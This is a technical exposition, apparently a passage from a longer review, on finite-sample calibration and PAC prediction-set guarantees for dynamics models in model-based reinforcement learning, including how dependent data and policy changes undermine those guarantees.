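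The bound is about forty times smaller than DKW's because it averages over calibration sets, and those that put a quantile too high cancel those that put it too low. The new value and the n calibration values are n + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so the new value is equally likely to take any rank among them and falls below the i-th smallest calibration value with probability i/(n + 1). The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over calibration sets, so an agent with one calibration set can still be off by four points.

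A randomized version of the method shows how weak a marginal guarantee can be. Marx and colleagues note that it is perfectly calibrated for every n, including n = 1. With a single calibration value u₁, it assigns a random level below 0.5 to outcomes with u < u₁ and a random level above 0.5 to the rest. If u₁ happens to exceed 90% of new values, then 90% of outcomes get a level below 0.5, when only half should.

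In tests on 17 data sets, Marx and colleagues found average calibration errors below 0.007 after recalibration, whichever type of model they started from. Sharpness varied much more. The predicted standard deviation averaged 0.562 when the score was the value u, as in the isotonic method, and 0.435 when the score was the number of predicted standard deviations between the outcome and the predicted mean. Both versions have a guarantee of the same order, so the guarantee does not help in choosing between them.

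### Why predicted probabilities are harder to calibrate

For one possible next state s′, let Y be 1 if the transition leads to s′ and 0 otherwise, and let f(X) be the probability the model assigns to s′. The discrete definition of calibration then becomes E[ Y | f(X) = p ] = p.

A neural network's output varies continuously, so among 1,000 calibration examples it might output 0.73142 only once. The observed frequency at that value is then either 0 or 1. Each predicted value has its own unknown frequency, and almost every value has at most one example. Quantile calibration avoids this difficulty because all n examples contribute to the estimate of a single curve.

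Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that this obstacle is fundamental. They ask a recalibration method for a predictor h that satisfies

|E[ Y | h(X) ] − h(X)| ≤ b

with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration set and the new example, for every original model and every distribution. Their theorem concerns recalibrators that are one-to-one, meaning that they never map two different predictions to the same value. No such method can bring b down to zero as n grows. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are both one-to-one.

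The proof compares two data distributions that cannot be distinguished using any calibration set. In one, Y is a fair coin toss regardless of the input, and the model's outputs vary continuously. The true frequency is then 0.5 at every prediction, so the interval h(X) ± b must contain 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α.

In the other world, every example is a random draw from a fixed, enormous list of examples drawn from the first world. No two entries have the same prediction, and h keeps the predictions distinct, so each value of h(X) belongs to one entry with one outcome. The true frequency at that value is the outcome itself, 0 or 1, so the interval has to contain it. If the list is much longer than n², the calibration set and the new example almost certainly include no entry twice, and they look exactly like draws from the first world. The interval must therefore contain the outcome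 in the first world as well.

If α is below one half, the interval must sometimes contain both 0.5 and the outcome. These are 0.5 apart, so b is at least 0.25 for every n. The limit Gupta and colleagues state also covers intervals of varying width, whose average width must be at least 0.5 − α.

An example from Angelopoulos and colleagues shows that a tiny change in forecasts can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster badly miscalibrated. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the event happens exactly when X is between 0.25 and 0.75. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose the forecast instead rises steadily from 0.4999 to 0.5001 as X goes from 0 to 1. Each forecast then identifies X, and therefore the outcome, so the true frequency given the forecast is always 0 or 1. The calibration error goes from 0 to about 0.5, although no decision is likely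 to depend on a change of 0.0001.

Platt scaling can still work well on a particular problem despite the theorem. If the true frequency changes smoothly with the prediction, examples with similar predictions provide information about each other, and a sigmoid may fit well. But this smoothness is an assumption about the data, and nobody has proved it for a learned dynamics model. The theorem applies directly to the discrete version of Malik and colleagues' method if R is Platt scaling. It does not apply to their robot experiments, which recalibrate quantiles and where the problem with the sigmoid is its shape.

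The theorem on the value of a policy is a partial exception, because its lemma needs only marginal calibration. An agent can check marginal calibration from a finite sample, because it involves only the average difference between Y and the prediction. For one outcome and 1,000 independent examples, the estimated average difference is within 8.6 percentage points of the true one with 95% probability.

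### What binning can guarantee

Histogram binning addresses this problem by making predictions share values. It sorts the calibration examples by predicted probability and divides them into B bins with equal numbers of examples. It then replaces every prediction in a bin with the fraction of that bin's examples in which the event happened. The recalibrated model has at most B different outputs, each estimated from about n/B examples.

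Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, every output is within

b = √( ln(2B/δ) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true frequency for that output, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. This is a PAC guarantee. The formula resembles the DKW band, with the examples in one bin taking the place of the whole calibration set.

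Earlier proofs required one part of the calibration set to fix the bin boundaries and another to estimate the frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas showed that the same data can do both. Once the boundaries are known, the examples strictly inside a bin behave like independent draws from that part of the distribution, so the method loses only the examples that lie on a boundary. They calculated that, for ten bins and an error of at most 0.1 on 90% of new examples, averaged over calibration sets, the older analysis requires about 17,500 examples and theirs 1,500. On real data about credit card defaults, 500 were enough.

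More bins make forecasts sharper but less reliable. For δ = 0.1, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 examples, which guarantees an error of at most 0.12. They suggest 10 bins for 5,000 examples (at most 0.08) and 22 bins for 20,000 (at most 0.06).

These errors are large for a planner that has to avoid rare accidents. In the icy bend example, going fast has an expected value of 1 − 11q, where q is the chance of sliding, and going slowly has a value of 0.5, so the car should slow down if q is above about 4.5%. If the true frequency in the relevant bin is 10%, an agent with ten bins needs about 8,900 transitions for the formula to guarantee, with 90% probability, that the estimate is above 4.5%. Exact binomial intervals for each bin would require several times fewer transitions, but a one-in-a-thousand accident would require many more. A model with many discrete states also needs a separate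 binning for each next state, and the resulting probabilities may not add up to 1.

### Whether anyone can measure the calibration error

Instead of relying on a guarantee for the method, an agent could measure the calibration error of the finished model. This works for quantile calibration because the reliability curve is an empirical distribution function, and the DKW inequality also bounds its error on fresh independent data.

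For predicted probabilities, the usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the prediction and the true frequency given that prediction:

ECE = E | E[ Y | f(X) ] − f(X) |.

In practice, people estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping similar predictions into bins and comparing each bin's average prediction with its observed frequency. Overestimates and underestimates cancel within a bin, so binning underestimates the error of a model with continuous outputs. Gupta and colleagues report that Kumar, Liang and Ma proved this in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). In the example with forecasts between 0.4999 and 0.5001, two bins give an estimate of 0.00005, but the true ECE is 0.5.

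Better estimators cannot solve this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if an upper bound on the ECE holds with probability 1 − δ for every distribution, then for any model with continuous outputs, the bound must be at least E|Y − f(X)|, the average distance between prediction and outcome, with the same probability. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions all lie close to 0.9, that distance is about 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Without further assumptions, nobody can certify an ECE below about 0.18 for this model, although its true ECE is zero.

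Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed fitting a smooth curve first and then binning its outputs, so that the calibration error can be measured. Their guarantee is only relative to the best curve in the chosen family. Gupta and colleagues object that even that curve may be badly calibrated.

Rossellini and colleagues extended the impossibility result from one-to-one recalibrators to any procedure that produces a model from n examples. If a procedure guarantees a small ECE for all distributions, then with high probability most of its predictions take at most n² distinct values, as long as the outcomes are not nearly deterministic. For 1,000 examples, the limit is a million values. This is far more than any practical binning scheme uses, but it rules out a continuous, strictly increasing curve.

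They also propose a measure that a finite sample can estimate, the cutoff calibration error:

max over intervals I of | E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) ∈ I} ] |.

The factor 1{f(X) ∈ I} is 1 if the prediction lies in the interval I and 0 otherwise. The measure adds up the errors within each range of predictions, such as "above 4.5%", so no single predicted value needs its own estimate. This suits decisions that depend on a threshold. If the cutoff error is c, then acting whenever the prediction exceeds the right threshold gives an average loss at most 2c higher than that of the best rule that acts only on high predictions. A small ECE also limits the loss relative to rules that use the predictions in any other way.

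Another measurable alternative, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated model, has no such link to decisions. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens 75% of the time. The forecast is slightly below 0.75 when the event will happen and slightly above when it will not. The distance is almost zero, because always forecasting 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated. But a user who acts when the forecast is at least 0.75 makes the wrong choice every time.

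Isotonic regression on yes-or-no outcomes keeps the cutoff error small without assumptions about the distribution. Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound of (30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n. Its constants are so large that the bound exceeds 1 for n = 1,000. The table lists how many calibration examples each bound requires at δ = 0.05.

| Guarantee | Recalibrator | Error of 10 points | Error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
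| Quantile calibration at every level | Empirical distribution | 185 | 18,400 |
| Probability calibration in each of ten bins | Histogram binning | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Cutoff calibration error | Isotonic regression | 126,000 | 12.6 million |
| Probability calibration at every output | Platt or temperature scaling | impossible | impossible |

The figures in the third row probably say more about the proof than about isotonic regression, which may need far less data in practice.

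### No useful guarantee for every state

Even with unlimited data, calibration on average does not protect the robot on rough ground. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) gives an example in which aiming for sharp forecasts makes this worse. The input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and x, so larger inputs have more variable outcomes. The 90% quantile of the outcome is 0.9x. But the predictions with the lowest average that still cover 90% of outcomes overall are x for inputs up to 0.9 and 0 for larger inputs. Outcomes always fall below the prediction for inputs up to 0.9 and never do for the larger inputs, where they vary most. This forecaster counts as sharper because its average prediction is 0.405 instead of 0.45.

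Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs are continuous, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input for all distributions. Suppose some method does, and let x be any state and action and y any outcome, however absurd. Now change the distribution so that one time in a billion the example is exactly (x, y), and otherwise it is drawn as before. Under the new distribution, the outcome is y whenever the input is exactly x, so the method's set C(x) must contain y for at least 90% of calibration sets.

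A calibration set of 1,000 examples has a one-in-a-million chance of including the special example. Without it, the data look the same as in the original world, so C(x) must also contain y about 90% of the time in the original world. The approximation error goes to zero as the change is made rarer. Since y was arbitrary, the same holds for every outcome, and for numerical outcomes the expected length of the set is infinite. The method does no better than one that ignores the data and returns the set of all outcomes with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. This is true even if the real world is simple and smooth, because the guarantee must also hold in worlds that are not.

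The robot's designer can get coverage for groups of states by dividing the calibration set into rough and smooth ground and fitting a separate threshold or recalibrator on each part. With 500 examples per group, the DKW band that holds for both groups at once is 6.6 percentage points wide on each side, compared with 4.3 for a single recalibrator fitted to all 1,000. The forecasts can still be overconfident on some kinds of rough ground. Finer groups soon run out of data, because dividing each of ten state coordinates into ten intervals would make ten billion groups.

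The alternative is to assume that neighbouring states behave alike. Liu and colleagues take the calibration examples within a certain distance of x and use the quantile of the model's errors on those examples. If the true quantile changes with x at no more than a fixed rate, the mean squared error of this estimate, averaged over inputs, shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input coordinates. They also show that no method can improve on this rate. Halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data with one coordinate and 4,096 times as much with ten. A good dynamics model helps, because its errors usually vary less from state to state than the outcomes do. Convergence can be arbitrarily slow without a limit on how fast the quantile changes, and such a limit may not hold for a walking robot, whose dynamics can change abruptly when a foot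 touches the ground.

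## How prediction sets obtain a PAC guarantee

A prediction set is a weaker claim than a probability. Histogram binning has to estimate a separate frequency for every probability the model can output, whereas a prediction set either contains the outcome or misses it, so an agent can estimate its coverage by counting misses on the calibration set. Park and colleagues use that count to derive a PAC guarantee for any forecaster and any data distribution, if the calibration examples are independent draws from that distribution.

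### The threshold rule

The rule starts from a trained forecaster f, which gives each outcome y a probability f(y | x) for the input x (a probability density if the outcome is continuous). For a number T, the prediction set contains every outcome whose forecast probability reaches a cutoff:

C_T(x) = { y : f(y | x) ≥ e^(−T) }.

Raising T lowers the cutoff, so every set grows or stays the same. The goal is therefore to find the smallest safe T. For a chosen miss rate ε and risk δ, the user follows four steps.

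1. Train f, and adjust its probabilities by temperature scaling on a second data set.
2. Find k, the largest whole number for which Σ_{i=0}^{k} (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ < δ.
3. Compute f(y | x) for each of the n calibration examples and sort the values from lowest to highest.
4. Skip the k lowest values and set the cutoff e^(−T) equal to the next one.

The sum in step 2 is the probability that an event with probability ε happens at most k times in n independent trials. If no two values are equal, exactly k calibration outcomes lie outside their prediction sets after step 4. If the sum is δ or more even for k = 0, the calibration set is too small, and the only safe choice is the set of all outcomes. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the calibration set is too small if it has fewer than 29 examples.

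### Why the rule works

Each example has the score t = −log f(y | x), which is high when the forecaster assigned the actual outcome a low probability. The outcome lies in C_T(x) exactly when t ≤ T, so the miss rate of C_T is the probability that a new score exceeds T. Fitting the prediction set means choosing a cutoff T for these scores, which are single numbers however complicated x and y are.

The miss rate falls as T rises. Let T* be the smallest threshold at which it equals ε. T* depends on the unknown distribution, so its value is also unknown, but the proof only requires that T* exists. The fitted threshold T̂ has a miss rate above ε only if it is lower than T*.

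Suppose this has happened. Then every score above T* is also above T̂. Step 4 ensures that at most k calibration scores exceed T̂, so at most k exceed T*. Each calibration score exceeds T* with probability ε, independently of the others, so the probability that at most k do is the sum in step 2, which is below δ. The fitted set therefore has a miss rate above ε for less than a fraction δ of calibration sets.

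A threshold T with a miss rate of exactly ε is certain to exist only if the miss rate is continuous in T. Park and colleagues therefore assume that no single score has positive probability. A forecaster that repeatedly outputs the same few probabilities breaks this assumption. Park and colleagues note that repeated values in the calibration set are a sign of this problem, and they suggest choosing a slightly larger T.

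In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) had already proved an equivalent result without assuming continuity. If the miss rate jumps as the threshold changes, let T* be the smallest threshold with a miss rate of at most ε. A score is then at or above T* with probability at least ε, so k or fewer such scores are no more likely than in the continuous case, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Continuity is needed only to show that a larger k would not be safe.

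### Marginal and PAC coverage with 100 examples

Suppose the agent has 100 calibration examples and wants a miss rate of at most 10%. It should allow fewer than 10 misses on those examples, because the count varies from one calibration set to the next.

| Rule | Calibration misses allowed | Calibration sets with a true miss rate above 10% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the target | 10 | 58% | 89.1% |
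| Conformal prediction, 90% target | 9 | 45% | 90.1% |
| PAC rule, δ = 0.05 | 4 | 2.4% | 95.0% |

These figures assume no tied scores. The PAC rule allows at most 4 misses because allowing 5 would fail on 5.8% of calibration sets, just over the limit.

Conformal prediction places its cutoff at the score with rank (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. Here the cutoff is the 91st smallest of the 100 scores, with 9 above it. Coverage averages 90.1%, so the marginal guarantee holds, but about one calibration set in eighteen gives coverage below 85%.

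Conformal prediction and the PAC rule differ only in the number of misses they allow. Vovk showed that a conformal predictor run at a nominal miss rate ε′ has a PAC guarantee whenever the binomial sum, taken up to ε′(n + 1) − 1 rounded down, is at most δ. With 100 examples and ε′ = 0.05, the sum runs up to 4. A user who wants the PAC guarantee in the table can therefore run ordinary conformal software with a 95% target instead of 90%. It is a coincidence that ε′ equals δ here. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is equivalent to Vovk's "with some work". They say they add calibrated neural networks, an efficient algorithm and the extension to reinforcement learning.

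Conversely, any set with a PAC guarantee also has a marginal one. In *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, Hulsman (2022) notes that its marginal coverage is at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ), which is 85.5% here. For the threshold rule, he proves a higher figure of 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 1), or 95.0%.

This extra coverage makes the sets larger. If forecast errors are normally distributed, an interval that covers 95% of outcomes is about 19% wider than one that covers 90%. More data reduces the extra coverage needed. With 1,000 examples, the PAC rule allows 84 misses, and average coverage falls to 91.5%.

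Statisticians studied both guarantees long before machine learning, under the name of tolerance regions. In 1941 Samuel Wilks showed how to choose two values from a sample of measurements so that, with a stated probability, the range between them contains at least a stated share of the whole population. That probability does not depend on how the population is distributed. Hulsman traces the later extensions to several dimensions, regions of any shape and populations with ties. Vovk explains that, once the forecaster is fixed, conformal prediction applies Wilks's method to its scores. The coverage guarantee that Park and colleagues found missing from work on recalibration was therefore essentially available in the 1940s, though for sets of outcomes rather than probabilities.

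### Why the rule fits only one number

The forecaster may have millions of parameters, but training fixes them all before the calibration set is used, and the rule then chooses only T. The candidate sets are nested, with larger T giving larger sets, so the rule fails only if it chooses T below T*.

The guarantee would no longer hold if the calibration set were also used to choose among many unrelated rules. Suppose there are 100 rules, each with a true miss rate of 10%. Each has a 2.4% chance of missing 4 or fewer of 100 calibration examples. If their misses are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one does this well, and a user who picked it would wrongly believe it safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a smaller version of this problem as an exercise, in which a user compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the more accurate one and loses the marginal guarantee.

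Temperature scaling is fitted on separate data for this reason. It never changes the order of the outcomes for a given input, but it can change their order across inputs, which matters because the cutoff is the same for all inputs. Park and colleagues give an example with three labels. The forecast for one input is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and for another (3/4, 1/4, 0). Any cutoff low enough to include the second label for the second input also includes all three labels for the first. Strong flattening leaves the first forecast unchanged and brings the second close to (1/2, 1/2, 0). A cutoff of 2/5 then includes the first two labels for the second input and none for the first.

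The proof holds for any fixed f, so temperature scaling affects the size of the sets but not their validity. Scaling usually helped in Park and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. It made the sets smaller for the AlexNet network but larger for GoogLeNet, so they advise considering both the scaled and the unscaled forecaster. A user can compare the two on the same calibration set by fitting each with a risk of δ/2. In the case with 100 examples, halving the risk to δ = 0.025 does not make the sets larger, because 4 misses are still allowed.

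Recalibrating the probabilities does not replace fitting the threshold. Park and colleagues also built sets by adding the most probable labels until their forecast probabilities summed to 99%. On ImageNet with temperature scaling, these sets omitted the true label slightly more often than the 1% target, and they were much larger than the sets from the threshold rule.

### How much data a small miss rate requires

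In their main experiments Park and colleagues ask for a miss rate of at most 1% with δ = 10⁻⁵. A standard tool for such guarantees is a bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a family of rules can fit. The dimension is 1 for a single threshold, and the bound then states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every T at once,

true miss rate ≤ calibration miss rate + √( (ln(2n) + 1 + ln(4/δ)) / n ).

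The square root is 6.8 percentage points with n = 5,000 and 3.5 with n = 20,000. Neither calibration set is large enough to certify a miss rate of 1%, even if the prediction sets miss none of the examples. Certifying 1% would take about 271,000 examples.

With the binomial rule, 1,146 examples are enough if none is missed, because 0.99¹¹⁴⁶ is just below 10⁻⁵. The VC bound, like the DKW band, does not account for the smaller variation in counts of rare events. Vovk also gives a simple formula for the nominal miss rate at which to run conformal prediction, ε′ = ε − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ). It has the same weakness, and at n = 5,000 it subtracts 3.4 percentage points from a target of 1%.

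Allowing no misses would waste data, because a single odd example could determine the size of every set. With 5,000 examples the rule allows 22 misses (0.44%), and with 20,000 it allows about 140 (0.7%). On ImageNet, with 20,000 calibration images, the measured miss rates were close to 0.7%, at 0.66% for AlexNet and 0.61% for GoogLeNet.

Lowering δ requires far fewer extra examples than lowering ε by the same factor. With no misses, the required n is roughly ln(1/δ)/ε. When ε is 1%, making δ ten times smaller adds about 230 examples, whereas making ε ten times smaller multiplies n by ten.

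### From one step to a whole trajectory

A planner needs to know where the robot might be over the next H steps, but one-step coverage does not provide this. Park and colleagues treat the whole trajectory of the next H states as a single outcome, with the initial state x₀ as the input and the policy held fixed. Each calibration example is a real run from a newly drawn initial state.

The forecaster for trajectories uses a one-step model that predicts a mean μ(x) and a covariance matrix Σ(x), the version of a variance for several coordinates. It first simulates a run without randomness, using each predicted mean as the next state:

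x̄₀ = x₀, and x̄ₜ₊₁ = μ(x̄ₜ).

It then adds up the predicted one-step variances along this run:

Σ̃ₜ = Σ(x̄₀) + Σ(x̄₁) + … + Σ(x̄ₜ₋₁).

The forecast for step t is a normal distribution with mean x̄ₜ and variance Σ̃ₜ, and the density of the whole trajectory is the product of the H densities. Temperature scaling first adjusts each step separately, which changes how the size of the set is divided among the steps. The threshold rule then finds one cutoff for the product.

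Park and colleagues call the summing of variances "a simple heuristic". It is correct if each step only adds independent noise to the previous state, but real dynamics also enlarge or shrink earlier errors. Suppose a state with one coordinate is multiplied by 1.1 at each step before noise of variance 1 is added. After 20 steps its true variance is about 211, or about 5 if the multiplier is 0.9. The heuristic gives 20 in both cases. Multiplying the densities also simplifies, by treating the errors at different steps as independent, although a robot that is off course at step 5 will probably still be off course at step 6.

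The guarantee holds even if the heuristic is inaccurate, because the proof needs only a fixed function that gives each trajectory a number. The number need not be a probability. The cutoff comes from real runs, so if the heuristic understates the spread, more calibration runs get low densities and the rule lowers the cutoff to include them. A poor heuristic does make the sets larger than necessary. On half-cheetah, Park and colleagues found that summing the variances gave smaller sets than using the one-step variances alone.

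Fitting one set for all H steps also takes less data than fitting a separate set for each step, which requires dividing the allowed miss rate and the risk among the steps. For 20 steps and a total miss rate of 1%, each separate set could miss only 0.05% of the time. Even with no misses allowed, fitting the separate sets would take about 29,000 runs, compared with 1,146 for a single set.

The resulting set is an ellipsoid in the space of whole trajectories. To check for a collision at one step, a planner can use the ellipsoid's projection onto that step's state. If the true trajectory lies in the set, each of its states lies in the corresponding projection, so with probability 1 − ε all H projections contain their true states simultaneously. The one-step recalibrators of Malik and colleagues offer no comparable guarantee.

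### Guaranteed intervals for probabilities

Some decisions need a probability rather than a set. The car at the icy bend has to weigh the chance of sliding against the time saved. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same binomial reasoning to bound such probabilities. Its method returns an interval for the chance that the classifier's top prediction is correct, and the calculation works for any yes-or-no event.

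The method groups the calibration examples by predicted probability, as histogram binning does, but the user fixes the K bins without looking at the calibration data. If a bin has m examples and the event happened in s of them, the method computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the bin's true frequency θ. At error level α, the interval excludes values of θ that make the observed count too unlikely, meaning that the probability of s or more events, or of s or fewer, is below α/2.

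Each interval misses its bin's true frequency with probability at most α. If α = δ/K, the probability that any of the K intervals misses is at most K × δ/K = δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, every interval contains its bin's true frequency. This holds for every input at once, because all inputs in a bin share one frequency. The impossibility result for continuous outputs does not apply, since there are only K frequencies to estimate.

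Suppose there are ten bins and δ = 0.1, so that α = 0.01. One bin contains 200 transitions, and the car slid in 20 of them. If θ were 5.3%, the probability of 20 or more slides would be about 0.005. If θ were 16.7%, the probability of 20 or fewer would be about the same. The interval therefore runs from 5.3% to 16.7%. The car should slow down if its chance of sliding is above 4.5%, and the whole interval is above that threshold. For the same bin, the histogram binning formula in the previous section gives an error of 11.5 points. Its interval runs from 0 to 21.5%, which includes 4.5%, so it would not show whether the car should slow down.

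Park, Li and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with 20 bins, 20,000 calibration images and δ = 0.01. The observed accuracy fell within the interval in every bin. Plain histogram binning had an estimated calibration error of 0.99%, but the intervals allowed an error anywhere from 0 to 3.76%, so the guarantee is much weaker than the typical result.

The intervals can still be useful, as another of their tests shows. They combined a fast classifier with a slow one that ran only when the fast one was not confident enough. The slow classifier had an error rate of 22.3%, and the combination was allowed 2 points more, or 24.3%. When they set the confidence threshold from each bin's observed frequency, the error rate was 24.5%, slightly over the limit. When they set it from the ends of the intervals, the error rate was 23.3%, and the combination still needed 32% less computation than the slow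 classifier. They also use the intervals to decide when a simulated robot should stop, with a guaranteed limit on the probability of an unsafe run.

### What the guarantees leave out

Like calibration, both guarantees hold only on average over states, and with prediction sets a density cutoff can make this problem worse. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the set is

μ ± σ √( 2(T − ln(σ√(2π))) ).

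Suppose the cutoff e^(−T) is 0.5 and the robot's speed forecasts are correct. If σ is 0.1 metres per second, the interval is μ ± 0.20 and contains the true speed 96% of the time. If σ is 0.2, the interval widens to μ ± 0.33, but coverage drops to 90%. If σ is 0.8, the whole density curve lies below the cutoff and the set is empty. The sets therefore miss the true speed most often in the states where the model is least certain, and a planner that treated an empty set as "no danger" would be badly wrong. Using |y − μ|/σ as the score avoids both problems because it makes every interval the same number of standard deviations wide. The same proof applies, although the average interval may be longer.

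Vovk measured how coverage differed between groups of examples in a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and a target miss rate of 5%. Over eight runs, the prediction sets missed 9.1% of spam and 3.6% of ordinary email. Fitting a separate threshold for each class brought both miss rates to about 5.1%. Vovk suggests keeping at least 100 examples in a typical group.

The guarantees do not ensure small sets either, because set size depends on the forecaster, as sharpness does in recalibration. In the ImageNet tests, more accurate networks produced smaller sets.

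Both methods also require independent calibration examples. Marginal coverage requires only that every ordering of the calibration and test examples be equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this weaker condition is not enough for PAC coverage, because the quantiles of the calibration scores may not converge to the true quantiles. Whole runs from independently drawn initial states are independent, but consecutive steps of one run generally are not. In one experiment, Park and colleagues took tens of thousands of pairs of neighbouring frames from 99 videos. Frames from the same video are hardly independent, so the binomial calculation probably overstates how much information those examples provide about new videos.

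The trajectory guarantee applies only to the policy that produced the calibration runs. If the agent uses the prediction sets to find a better policy and then follows it, the new runs come from a different distribution, and the proof no longer bounds the sets' miss rate. Park and colleagues leave policy updates to future work. Park, Li and colleagues state that their method cannot handle such changes in the input distribution, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning.

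## What happens to the guarantees when the agent changes its behaviour

The finite-sample guarantees described so far require calibration examples that are independent and come from the distribution the agent will face later. Reinforcement learning data usually meet neither condition. Consecutive steps of an episode (one run from a starting state to the next reset) depend on each other, and most recorded transitions come from policies the agent has since replaced. The planner also chooses actions for which the model predicts high rewards, so it tends to pick the states and actions where the model is too optimistic.

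### Independent episodes, dependent steps

A robot that slips at one step is usually still slipping at the next, so if its predictions miss at both steps, the second miss adds little information. The amount of information in a long run depends on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the current state is almost independent of the starting state. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves that split conformal prediction approximately keeps its coverage on dependent data if the process is stationary and the dependence fades quickly enough. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) bounds the lost coverage for Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The loss is negligible only if the calibration set is much larger than the mixing time. An agent with a fixed policy produces such a chain, but the mixing time is unknown,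 and the process stops being stationary when the policy changes.

Counting episodes is safer than counting steps, because whole episodes are independent if each starts from a fresh random state and the policy stays fixed. Suppose a robot records ten episodes of 1,000 steps and its prediction sets never miss. Treating the 10,000 steps as independent would certify 99.97% coverage with 95% confidence. But if a share q of all episodes is free of misses, the probability of ten miss-free episodes in a row is q¹⁰, which is 5% when q is 0.74. Ten episodes therefore certify only about 74% coverage at the same confidence. Certifying 90% takes 29 episodes without a miss, and 99% takes 299.

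One-step coverage needs this caution too. Suppose 26% of the robot's episodes start on ice, where the model misses at every step, and the model never misses elsewhere. One-step coverage is then 74%, but there is a 5% chance that none of the ten recorded episodes starts on ice.

### From one step to a whole episode

If one-step sets cover 90% of outcomes and their misses are independent, a run of 20 steps stays inside all its sets with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Real misses are rarely independent. With one-step coverage of 90%, the share of runs without a miss can be anywhere from zero, if every run has two misses, to 90%, if all the misses fall in the same 10% of runs.

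The earlier limit of 0.05% per step, for a total of 1% over 20 steps, comes from the union bound, which adds up the miss rates and so holds for any dependence between misses. If misses were independent, the limit would rise only to 0.0502%. The bound is needlessly strict when misses cluster in a few bad runs, as they usually do in robotics.

The trajectory sets in the previous section avoid the problem by scoring the whole run with one number. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score, the largest prediction error at any step, which gives a tube of constant width around the predicted path.

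### Why a new policy voids the guarantee

When an agent changes its behaviour, the states and actions its model has to predict also change. This is called policy shift, and it can lower coverage even if the model and the environment stay the same. The robot's 90% intervals cover 80% of outcomes on rough ground and 100% on smooth ground, so coverage is 90% when it spends half its time on each. If the robot spends 80% of its time on rough ground under a new policy, coverage drops to 84%.

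A planner makes this worse because it favours action sequences whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 sequences that would all earn the same return, and the model's errors in predicting those returns are independent and normally distributed. For any sequence chosen in advance, the model's 90% interval contains the true return with probability 90%. But the planner picks the sequence with the highest predicted return, which here is the one with the largest error. Its interval lies entirely above the true return if that error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

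*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for policies. Conformal methods can cover the outcomes of a policy fixed beforehand, but using the prediction sets to select a policy breaks the guarantee, because the policy then depends on the calibration data.

A wide safety margin does not help if the designer measured it under another policy. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single coordinate x that must not fall below 0. In the model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The calibration policy always sends the same negative command, which actually increases x, so every calibration run is safe.

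Let that command be −1, and let each run last one second and start uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The model's largest error is then below about 6.2 in 90% of runs. A standard safety controller that uses 6.2 as its margin (with a decay rate of 1) requires u ≥ 6.2 − x. Under the model, such commands keep x above 0 despite any error up to 6.2. In reality they push x down, and every run leaves the safe region within about an eighth of a second. The model's error during these runs is at least 12, about twice the margin.

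Changing the margin changes the policy, which can in turn change the correct margin. A PAC threshold is no safer here than one with a marginal guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that its PAC guarantee may become invalid once updated margins change the control policies.

### Reweighting old data for a new policy

If the dynamics stay the same, only the inputs shift, and there is a formula for the shift. Let d(s) be a policy's state occupancy, meaning how often it visits state s. The old and new policies produce transitions with the distributions

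P(s, a, s′) = d_old(s) · π_old(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a),

Q(s, a, s′) = d_new(s) · π_new(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a).

Dividing Q by P cancels the unknown dynamics T and leaves the density ratio

w(s, a) = [ d_new(s) / d_old(s) ] × [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ].

Mittal and Gupta (2026) derive this ratio in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* and use it in weighted conformal prediction, a method from 2019. The method gives each calibration score a mass proportional to its weight w. It assigns the new input's weight to a score of infinity, since the new score is unknown and might be the largest. The cutoff is the smallest score with at most ε of the total mass above it. If the weights use the true ratio, coverage under the new policy is at least 1 − ε.

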